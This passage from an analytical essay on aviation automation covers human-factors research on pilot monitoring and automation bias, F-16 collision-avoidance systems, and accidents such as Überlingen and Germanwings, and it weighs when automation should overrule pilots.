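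But displaying a substitute speed would probably not have saved this crew by itself. The left display was correct again 15 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and the pilot flying still pulled back on the stick. A substitute speed would have helped mainly by letting the computers keep the autopilot and the stall protection working. On the actual flight, the system stayed in alternate law after the speeds recovered.

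Automatically holding pitch and thrust would have been simpler. The A330 already did part of this. It locked the thrust, and alternate law tends to keep the flight path steady when the stick is centred. It lacked a function to hold the wings level and a clear message that the pilots did not need to act at once. The computer would also have to set a suitable thrust, since the lock can freeze the engines at a low setting. In most cases, a two-minute hold would have lasted until the ice cleared.

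A hold would most likely have been better for Air France 447 than immediate handover, provided the pilot left the stick alone. It would have made less difference to the 13 crews who did much the same by hand. It would be safe only if the aircraft was flying steadily when the airspeed readings failed and its attitude data were sound. Keeping the ordinary automation connected would have been worse than either a hold or immediate handover. On two of the 13 flights, the automatic thrust stayed on and engine speed swung between 48% and 100%. On two others, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong.

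Airlines replaced the vulnerable probes after the crash, and regulators changed the rules for airspeed sensors and pilot training. More aircraft now also have backup speed displays. Airbus's Backup Speed Scale uses angle of attack to show pilots whether they are flying too slow or too fast. Its early version required them to switch off all three air-data units and was not for use above 25,000 feet, so it would not have suited this emergency. The Boeing 787 and newer Airbus designs can display a calculated speed when the normal readings fail, even if the crew has not yet diagnosed the fault.

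## Experiments on whether pilots notice errors and can take over

Air France 447's pilots got control back just when flying had become harder, and they had little practice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described this problem 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants but includes some examples from flight decks. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the person standing by in case it fails, and that automation deprives this person of practice.

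Researchers have since used simulators, questionnaires and incident reports to test whether parts of her argument hold for pilots. Their results bear on the chances that a crew notices a fault (n), decides correctly (d) and acts effectively (a), which are three terms in the first section's inequality.

### Why reliable automation makes rescue harder

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice watches the system and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. The skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automated process for years may have become inexperienced again. They will also find it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy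 input. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

Knowledge also fades without frequent use, and people learn how a process behaves mostly by controlling it and seeing the result. They also need a picture of what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. The captain of Air France 447 had less than three minutes to do so between returning to the cockpit and impact.

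Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She also thought it odd to install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, and then ask the person to check its decisions. She called this an impossible task, because the operator can't follow the calculations and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

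That goes too far for flying, where a rough judgement of the result is often enough to spot an error. James Albright could not have checked his 747's navigation calculations, but he could see that an aircraft bound for Tokyo should not be turning towards Kamchatka. Bainbridge's other conclusion has held up better: the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, she suggested. Her paper is an argument and gives no rates, so estimates of the size of the problem have to come from other sources.

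### What pilots watch

Pilots who don't know which mode the automation is in will have trouble recognising when it does something wrong. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) combined pilots' accounts of using the flight management system in service with an experiment on how well they understood and tracked it. Training and airline flying had made the pilots proficient at standard tasks, but Sarter and Woods found that even pilots with considerable experience had gaps in their understanding of how the system worked and had trouble following what it was doing in some situations. They attributed this partly to displays that showed too little.

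In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded where twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour simulator flight, which included events that tested their grasp of the automation. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude far more than the labels showing the automation's mode. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. At other times they saw the label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft.

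These habits make some sense, because a pilot who watches speed and altitude can catch an error whatever its cause, including one that no label shows. A look at the speed would have saved Asiana 214 even if no one had noticed the word HOLD. But speed and altitude change only after the aircraft has begun to respond to the error, so pilots who monitor this way catch mistakes late.

Eye tracking is also an imperfect measure of noticing. Mumaw and Billman warn in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that pilots can look straight at an indication without being aware of it, and can know things they have not looked at directly. Most of these studies have recorded the pilot who is flying. Because so little research had looked at the other pilot, whose main job is to monitor, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument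 Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*.

### Explaining what the automation did

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested understanding separately from attention. They gave airline pilots written descriptions of events in which automation that was working correctly had done something unexpected, and asked them for as many explanations as they could think of. Of the 202 questionnaires, 178 were usable. Every pilot got the take-off event, and each of the other events went to half of the pilots.

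| What happened | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable | Pilots with no acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn to join the runway's radio beam, the aircraft flew through the beam | It could not turn tightly enough within the autopilot's rules | 83% | 9% |
| The pilot set a lower altitude as the autopilot began to level off, but the aircraft kept climbing | The autopilot had entered a mode that ignored the new setting | 49% | 42% |
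| The pilot selected a turn just after take-off, but the aircraft flew straight on | The autopilot would not turn below a certain altitude | 48% | 32% |
| The crew entered a new runway, but the aircraft held its heading | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29% | 58% |
| The crew programmed the descent properly, but the aircraft missed a height restriction | Whether it could comply depended on calculations the pilots could not see | 21% | 61% |

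Pilots did best on the first event because the same problem would have come up when flying by hand. They did worst on the last two, which depended on how the flight management computer stores and processes a route.

Neither flight hours, years of experience, rank nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted the quality of the answers, even though the captains had flown 10,854 hours on average and the first officers 2,418. This fits Bainbridge's point about feedback. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and carries on may never find out why it misbehaved, and so may not learn the answer even after thousands of hours of flying.

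The questionnaire was easier than a cockpit in that the pilots were in no danger. It was harder in that they had no displays to consult, and some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. They also had to explain the events, which an override does not always require. A pilot who sees that the aircraft isn't turning away from a hill can take over and turn it by hand. Understanding matters more when the obvious response leaves the fault in place, as on Turkish Airlines 1951, where the crew didn't know which altimeter the autothrottle used.

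### A false fire warning

The case for human override depends on pilots rejecting a false message from a system that seems to be working. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this with a false engine-fire warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco, with displays much like a 747-400's. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could show whether an engine was on fire. The alerting system then reported a fire that no other indicator supported.

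Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

The pilots knew the right check and agreed that it was necessary, but they shut down an engine without doing it. This is worse for the override argument than ignorance would be, because more knowledge would not obviously have helped. A pilot in doubt might reasonably shut down an engine, since ignoring a real fire may destroy the aircraft and a 747 flies safely on three engines, but these pilots did not defend their decision that way.

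The researchers used the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely on the automation's message instead of looking at the other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the automation doesn't alert them, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction. Aviation Today reported that in another group's experiment, a quarter of the pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with three quarters of the crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition for them.

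In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students at a computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and said what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. There were 100 events over about 67 minutes. The aid did not announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

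On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They relied on the aid instead of checking for themselves even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

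Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they gained about 11. From the overall difference of five, they must have lost about six on the 12 events where it failed. That is a gain of roughly 0.13 per good prompt and a loss of 0.52 per bad one. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would break even when a share s of its prompts were bad:

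0.13 × (1 − s) = 0.52 × s, so s = 0.2

The aid would therefore have been worth having as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. Aircraft systems fail far less often than that. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and one wrong instruction about an engine can matter more than hundreds of helpful reminders. The participants were also students earning course credit, who lost nothing when they made mistakes.

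### Surprises in airline service

Experimenters decide when failures occur in the laboratory, so these experiments can't show how often automation surprises happen in service. To find that out, researchers have asked pilots and read their reports.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used a survey of 200 pilots, recruited largely through the Dutch airline pilots' association. The pilots answered questions about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The estimated rate was about three surprises per pilot per year, or roughly one in every 110 flights for the median pilot, who flew 28 flights a month. Nine in ten of the reported surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage.

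Of those who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, while an alert had warned 7% and the other pilot had warned 5%. The 89% is not a value for n, because the survey asked only about occasions when a pilot had exclaimed at what the automation was doing, which excludes errors that went unnoticed. For example, the crew of Korean Air Lines 007 could have reported no surprise even while flying off course over Kamchatka.

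De Boer and Dekker compared two explanations of pilots' surprise. In one, pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. In the other, they fit what they see into their existing picture of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. The researchers preferred the second, partly because 59% of the pilots said their trust had not changed after the event and few blamed excessive trust.

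This evidence is weaker than it looks. Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause of 63% of the events, and De Boer and Dekker counted these answers as misunderstandings, reasoning that certified systems seldom fail. That is probably right for many of them, but it is an assumption about the cases the survey was meant to explain. Pilots cited excessive trust in 38 of the 180 events (21%). The paper's figure of 12% is a share of all the causes they listed. People are also unlikely to be good judges of their own complacency. Skitka's students, for example, followed their aid even though they rated it as mediocre.

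In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) examined 234 reports from 2012 in which automation had surprised an airline crew. The crews had sent them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American scheme run by NASA. Pilots were the first to detect the problem in 78% of cases, but in 64% of all cases the aircraft's speed, course or height had changed substantially before the crew noticed. One would expect this from the eye-tracking study, in which pilots watched the flight path more than the mode labels.

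Controllers noticed before the pilots in 63% of the cases where the aircraft went off course. The true share may be lower, because the reporting scheme gives pilots some protection from penalties and so a reason to report deviations that a controller has already seen.

Trippe and Mauro could determine the origin of 213 of these surprises. Of those, 66% began with the pilots' own actions in operating the automation, and in about half of that group the crew had been trying to follow a controller's instruction. The automation or another aircraft system started 24%. Surveys and reports of surprise are therefore mainly evidence about mode confusion and programming slips, and provide less evidence about the rarer case in which the automation has accepted false data and the crew has to reject it.

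The reports also show that crews can recover without taking over by hand. In the reports where Trippe and Mauro could tell how the crew recovered, 45% of crews switched to manual control and the rest kept using some automation. A pilot who knows which layer of automation has gone wrong can turn it off and keep using the others.

### Skills that last and skills that fade

Bainbridge treated manual skill and diagnostic skill separately, and the two seem to decay differently. NASA Ames research psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested both in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation.

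The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was flying also did worse on these tasks. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) described the finding in terms of critical thinking, which pilots need in unfamiliar situations.

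The last task on that list matters most for override. A pilot who can fly a smooth approach by hand but is slow to recognise a failed instrument has a good a but a poor n. More hand-flying, the usual remedy, would mostly exercise the skill that had held up better. It may still help indirectly, as the NTSB thought it would have on Asiana 214.

Sixteen pilots are too few for a firm conclusion, and the link with mind-wandering does not show which caused which. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants relied on operators who had once controlled the process by hand, and whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Many of the airline pilots tested in 2014 had likewise learned to fly before automation handled most of a flight. Pilots who have used automation since training might not have the same skills to retain.

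### Surprise as an experimental condition

A pilot may have a skill but be unable to use it when something unexpected happens. Startle passes quickly, but surprise can last much longer because the pilot has to find a new explanation for what is happening and may still be interpreting new information according to the old one.

Annemarie Landman and colleagues isolated the effect of surprise in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Airline pilots recovered from a stall in a simulator, both when they expected it and when they did not. They had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. The same pilots flew both versions, so a difference in ability between two groups cannot explain the result. This result helps explain why a pilot can pass a stall exercise in training and then pull back on the stick in a real stall,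 as happened on Air France 447.

Experiments probably overstate n, because participants arrive expecting some kind of trouble, even if the particular failure surprises them. Skitka's students met 12 failures in little more than an hour, whereas the Dutch pilots met one surprise in more than a hundred flights. A session of an hour or two also can't reproduce the kind of inattention Bainbridge described, which builds up over months in which checking hardly ever reveals anything.

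Other features of simulator experiments can make pilots look worse than they would in real flight. Participants may take less care because no lives are at risk, and the experimenter chooses events that are likely to catch people out. The false fire warning test measured how pilots responded to one convincing message, so we can't infer from it what share of all false messages they would accept.

An experiment with few pilots can show that a problem is common but not that it is rare. Suppose 20 pilots fly a scenario and all of them notice the fault. Even if the true chance of missing it were 14%, this would happen about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Records from airline service can't fill the gap because they leave out many of the cases that pilots handled successfully.

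### Which remedies have measured effects

Telling pilots to be careful is the easiest remedy, but it has done little. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect on errors. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people check more, or conscientious people may both check more and feel more accountable, so an airline can't count on getting the same effect by telling pilots they are accountable.

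A second pilot is aviation's traditional safeguard. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events when the automation was silent (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense because pilots can learn to question a message, but they have no cue to question anything when the automation is silent.

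That result weakens the assumption that two people checking the same display provide two independent checks. If each has a 40% chance of missing a fault, two independent observers would both miss it 16% of the time. If both rely on the same aid and look away for the same reason, the figure could stay near 40%. The result is not enough to justify flying with a single pilot, because an airliner's second pilot also shares the workload and can take over if the other falls ill.

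Training pilots in how the automation works is a more ambitious remedy. Mauro and colleagues want pilots to know four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches the target or fails to. The crew of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 lacked the second piece of knowledge. The proposal is sensible, but the study measured the gap in pilots' knowledge and did not test whether a course would close it.

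The evidence is better for practice with unexpected events. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues gave one group of pilots varied scenarios in an unpredictable order and another group a more predictable programme. The first group did better when a problem later surprised them. Bainbridge had already argued for a similar approach, reasoning that no simulator can present a fault nobody has imagined. She wrote that training should therefore teach general strategies, using events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Although Landman's groups were small and the experiment can't show how long the benefit would last, it did measure performance under surprise, which the training is meant to improve.

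Training in monitoring is harder to evaluate. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, describe a NASA project that assessed pilots' monitoring in a simulator before and after a course. The course taught pilots to keep asking what the aircraft is doing and to look for the answer. Eye tracking can show whether pilots look at different things after the course. By Mumaw and Billman's argument, only a further test, such as a hidden fault, would show whether they understand more of what they see.

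Designers can also change what pilots see. Trippe and Mauro recommend displays that show the path the automation is going to fly, so that pilots can see a programming error before the aircraft acts on it. This would address the late detection of errors that recurs in their reports, but they did not test such a display. The comparison between paper checklists and automatic sensing suggests that design can have a large effect, though not always a good one. The share of engine shutdowns differed by a factor of three, and the results were worse with automatic sensing, the more advanced equipment.

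A newer idea is for the automation to adjust how much it does to suit the pilot's workload. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a US Army literature review, describes systems that would estimate workload from heart activity, brain activity, eye movements or the phase of flight. The automation would take on more when the pilot was overloaded and hand tasks back when the pilot had too little to do. This would directly address Bainbridge's problem by giving pilots regular practice and keeping them aware of what the aircraft was doing.

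It would also make the automation change its own behaviour more often, and pilots in the eye-tracking study often missed such changes even though there were far fewer of them. Vogl and colleagues recognise this danger and ask for clear signals whenever control passes between pilot and machine. A label on a display would probably not be a clear enough signal.

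## When the machine should overrule the pilot

The pilots in those experiments were awake and trying to fly safely. A fighter pilot may black out in a hard turn, and a few airline pilots have set out to destroy their own aircraft. Such pilots cannot or will not save the flight, so only the automation or someone else aboard can. Perhaps automation should also overrule some alert, well-meaning pilots who cannot see enough of the situation to judge it.

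### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Tight turns and hard pull-ups can drain enough blood from a fighter pilot's head to cause a blackout. According to research cited in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025), the total incapacity lasts 28 seconds. A jet in a steep dive can fall nearly 5,000 metres in that time, and a warning is useless to a pilot who cannot hear it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls ground collisions the leading cause of F-16 fatalities.

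Since November 2014, F-16s have had an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. Its computer stores a map of terrain heights and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at that moment. The system does nothing until that path would only just clear the terrain by a set buffer. It then flies the maneuver itself and returns control to the pilot.

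The system can wait that long because nobody has to react. In a pull-out from a dive, an aircraft loses a height of about

R × (1 − cos γ), with R = V² ÷ 4g

Here γ is the dive angle, V the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. R is the radius of the curve in a 5 g pull, with gravity cancelling about 1 g. At 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) and 45 degrees, R is about 1,590 metres and the jet loses about 470 metres of height. It is descending at 177 metres per second when the pull-out begins, so a warning that gives the pilot three seconds to react must sound about 530 metres above the point where an automatic recovery could start. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a warning with that much margin would sound on many flights that were in no danger.

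Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a nuisance, and Altunkaya and Özkol report a consensus that a nuisance-free one is "timely and aggressive". In their formal definition, the aircraft's closest approach to the ground must equal the buffer exactly, and at least one control command must be at its maximum until the aircraft reaches that point. An early, gentle recovery fails this standard even if it saves the aircraft, because the pilot could have waited longer and pulled harder. The standard matters because a pilot will stop trusting a system that keeps interrupting.

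The system must also "do no harm". The recovery must not injure the pilot, overstress the aircraft or send it out of control, and the pilot must be able to intervene. In the F-16, the pilot can stop a recovery by holding down a paddle switch on the stick. The switch barely weakens protection for unconscious pilots, the system's main purpose, because they won't press it. A disoriented pilot might press it and stop a needed recovery, but the switch also protects pilots from a recovery that the computer should not have begun.

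By 2019 Auto-GCAS had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft, and today's total is at least that high. Planners had projected that it would save nine pilots and 11 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, so it had already delivered most of the expected benefit. Counting a "save" requires a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered alone, but there is little doubt when the pilot had blacked out. The count leaves out any harm from needless recoveries, so it does not show the net benefit.

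Altunkaya and Özkol's design avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives. These simulations are a fair test of the geometry but a poor guide to what would happen if the terrain map or the aircraft's position estimate was wrong, which is the more worrying question for an airliner.

### Sharing control at the limit

Auto-GCAS takes over completely for a few seconds, while software called Guardrails takes over gradually. Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test advanced autonomy. In September 2024, a pilot aboard flew 14 tests over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California, often with instructions to try to break the limits.

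Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn away from the boundary, and finds the smallest margin, m, that the predicted path would leave. It then mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βm)

The designers choose β, which sets how close to the limit the software begins to interfere. With a made-up β of 0.01 per foot, λ is 0.007 at a margin of 500 feet, so the pilot would notice nothing. λ rises to 0.37 at 100 feet and 0.82 at 20 feet. If the pilot then pulls for 2 g to climb through a ceiling and the backup command is 1 g, the aircraft receives a command of 0.18 × 2 + 0.82 × 1, or about 1.2 g. At the limit, λ is 1 and the pilot's command has no effect.

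In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700. The pilot tried to fly through each in turn, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ, the weight given to the backup command, never quite reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. It dropped quickly when the pilot steered away from the limit. But while the pilot kept pushing near a limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. As the margin shrank, the backup command gained weight and moved the aircraft away. The margin then grew, the pilot's command regained weight, and the cycle repeated.

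The researchers knew they could reduce this by making λ rise faster near the limit or by using a stronger backup manoeuvre, but either change would have taken more authority from the pilot, and they gave priority to preserving it. They made the opposite compromise on timing. Near the floor, Guardrails began to act relatively far from the limit, which Altunkaya and Özkol would count as a nuisance.

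In another test, the pilot flew towards a geofence, a virtual boundary around permitted airspace, and tried aggressively to roll towards it for about 25 seconds. λ stayed close to 1, which reduced the pilot's partial authority to almost nothing, and the aircraft flew along the boundary. In a later test, however, the pilot took over and ended the run, so a person still had the final say.

Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails passed all 14 tests, though the measured load on the aircraft exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. This happened because the mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model, which treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and assumes an angle of attack of zero, while the real controls responded in more complicated ways. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, and they suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. Those limits would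 be important on an airliner, because software that protects altitude but lets speed fall replaces one danger with another. Singletary also runs a company, 3Laws, that turns this research into products.

The tests are good evidence that software can restrain a hostile pilot smoothly. But the paper describes no test in which Guardrails received false data, so the tests provide little evidence of how it would handle the fault that led MCAS to crash two sound aircraft.

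### Überlingen

An alert pilot may also be in a poor position to judge. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. The units on the two aircraft exchange signals to coordinate their instructions, directing one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

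The Swiss controller responsible for both aircraft noticed the conflict late. He was working two positions alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment, including a visual conflict warning. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the 757's crew to descend.

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. An instructor on the flight deck answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending. The 757's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend as well, and the two aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard, many of them children on a school trip.

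The Tupolev's crew had reason to follow the controller, because their operations manual ranked a controller's instructions above TCAS. German investigators found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets came within about 135 metres of each other after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. About 100 people were hurt. ICAO has since made clear that pilots are to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

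The case for that rule rests on coordination between aircraft as well as the machine's accuracy. TCAS coordinates the instructions it gives to two aircraft, and neither crew can see what the other has been told. A crew that improvises may choose a manoeuvre that would have been safe if the other aircraft had stayed level. Over Überlingen, the controller couldn't see the instructions either. In most of the accidents described so far, a pilot's independence from the automation helped by giving the crew a second opinion, but here it was a hazard because the safety of each aircraft depended on both crews following their TCAS instructions.

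TCAS also had a weakness that night. Once the Tupolev failed to climb, it became dangerous for the 757 to descend, but TCAS instructed the 757's crew to descend faster. A later version of the software is better at detecting such a situation and reversing its instructions. The rule that crews should obey TCAS was right, and it was also right to improve the system. On some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the TCAS manoeuvre itself, which removes the delay while a startled pilot decides.

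### An automatic landing with two pilots aboard

Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, takes over for much longer. If the pilot cannot fly, it picks an airport, contacts controllers and lands the aircraft. Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights* reports that more than 2,000 aircraft have it. Most are small private and business aeroplanes, many with one pilot. Passengers can start the system with a button, and it can also start automatically.

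Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, towards the Denver area. The cabin lost pressure. The two pilots, the only people aboard, put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically because the cabin air had become too thin. It announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated and landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport. According to the operator, both pilots were conscious throughout. They chose to leave the system on, given the icing, the mountains and the uncertain emergency.

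The radio message was false, though reasonable given the data the system had. Thin air often disables pilots, and software cannot easily distinguish two silent pilots in masks from two unconscious ones. The mistake did no harm because landing was a good response in either case. A system that acts on a guess about the pilot's condition is much safer when its response is also suitable if the guess is wrong.

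The flight shows that Autoland can complete a real emergency landing. Autoland did not overrule anyone, since either pilot could have taken back control by pressing the autopilot disconnect button. That feature is right for its purpose, but it means Autoland cannot stop a conscious pilot who intends harm.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and turned the altitude selector from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The autopilot flew the aircraft down for about ten minutes until it hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

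Nothing on the aircraft was faulty. A selected altitude of 100 feet is a valid entry, and pilots select low altitudes on flights to airports near sea level. In the Alps it was absurd, since the ground ahead rose above 5,000 feet. The A320's hard limits did not prevent the descent, because it stayed within all of them. Software could have compared the selected altitude with a terrain map and asked for confirmation. But such a request goes to whoever is at the controls, and this co-pilot would have confirmed the entry. The terrain warning to pull up sounded in the last half-minute, and he did not respond.

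The locked cockpit door then kept the second pilot, the captain, from intervening. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines had fitted reinforced doors to keep hijackers out. Crew outside could enter an emergency code, but a person inside could block it, in case hijackers had forced someone to reveal the code. The captain called through the door and somebody tried to break it down. He knew something was wrong and knew what to do, but he could not complete the last step in the chain from the first section, which was to reach the controls.

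The French investigators found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for the co-pilot two weeks before the crash and that nobody had told the airline. Within days of the crash, EASA recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times. It relaxed this recommendation in 2016, letting airlines assess the risk themselves.

### The flydubai attack

On 30 September 2026, flydubai Flight 1073 was flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv with 174 people aboard when the co-pilot, a 29-year-old Omani, allegedly surprised the captain and attacked him with the cockpit's emergency axe (Pavithran, 2026, *flydubai incident*). Investigators say the co-pilot planned to crash the Boeing 737 MAX into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport. This account comes mostly from the Attorney-General of the United Arab Emirates, Hamad Saif Al Shamsi, and its claims about the co-pilot are still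 allegations.

During the struggle, the aircraft fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds, according to *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026), or 14,000 feet in 29 seconds, according to The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar’s heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety*. Either way, it descended at an average of around 30,000 feet per minute, more than ten times the ordinary rate.

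The captain, Smit Machchhar, fought back despite head injuries. A pilot travelling as a passenger to fly the return leg noticed the cockpit door opening and closing oddly. According to the Attorney-General, he used the access code, found the co-pilot attacking the captain and restrained the co-pilot with help from a cabin crew member and several passengers. Gulf News' *flydubai incident* says the return flight's captain and co-pilot then regained control and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

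Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026) gave an earlier version, in which the injured captain opened the door and let the rescuers in. Both versions may be true, since the door apparently moved several times. The difference matters for anyone redesigning the door, because the rescue depended either on a badly hurt captain reaching the lock or on the code working because the attacker was too busy to block the keypad. The Germanwings co-pilot had been free to block it.

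The suspect has reportedly confessed in his lawyer's presence and said he acted alone. When flydubai resumed its Tel Aviv flights more than two months later, the Attorney-General's allegation about the terminal still stood, according to The Times of Israel's *Flydubai flight lands in Tel Aviv for first time since thwarted attack*. By then, Israel had tightened the vetting and nationality rules for foreign airlines' crews.

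Both sides of the debate can cite this incident. A trusted pilot, with every right to be at the controls, nearly killed 174 people, which supports automatic takeover. But people also saved them, and did things no existing system could do, such as overpowering an attacker. The rescue is still weak evidence for relying on people in future, because two spare pilots qualified to fly the aircraft happened to be aboard and one was watching the door. On most flights, the passengers who broke into the cockpit would have had only a wounded captain to fly the aircraft.

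### How often an automatic takeover could be wrong

*Cel mai mare pericol la zborul cu avionul* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports at least 800 deaths since 2005 in crashes that American officials suspect or have confirmed were deliberate. It names four flights, including the Germanwings flight, whose crash is officially accepted as deliberate. The other three are the Malaysia Airlines flight that disappeared in 2014, a China Eastern flight that crashed in 2022 and an Air India flight that crashed in 2025. These three account for more than 600 deaths, but local investigators have not concluded that any of them was deliberate.

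Between 2005 and 2025, annual deaths in commercial aviation fell by 35% while flights rose by 37%, so deaths per flight roughly halved. Deliberate crashes can therefore make up a growing share of deaths even if they are no more common. Thomas Anthony, who directs an aviation safety programme at the University of Southern California, argued that a faulty cockpit system with the same record as deliberate crashes would have caused general alarm.

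A system that could take control from any pilot who was about to crash on purpose would be worth having if it prevented more crashes than it caused. Airlines make very roughly 35 million flights a year, or 700 million in 20 years. If all four named crashes were deliberate and the system would have stopped three of them, it would have to cause fewer than three crashes by wrongly taking over in those 700 million flights, or fewer than about one in 233 million. If only Germanwings was deliberate and the system would have stopped it, the rate would have to be below one in 700 million.

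Airbus's limit for the worst kind of dive is one per billion flight hours, or one in 500 million flights if the average flight lasts two hours. A takeover system that met this limit would save lives overall if the American officials are right about all four crashes, but it would kill more people than it saved if Germanwings was the only one. A system that missed the limit by a factor of 36, as the A330 and A340 did, would crash one flight in 14 million, far more often than the pilots it guarded against.

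These rough estimates treat all crashes as equally deadly, and they depend on events so rare that one more or one fewer changes the answer. But the system would still have to be extremely reliable, because it would have to monitor hundreds of millions of flights by honest pilots to catch a handful by dishonest ones.

### Refusing to hit the ground

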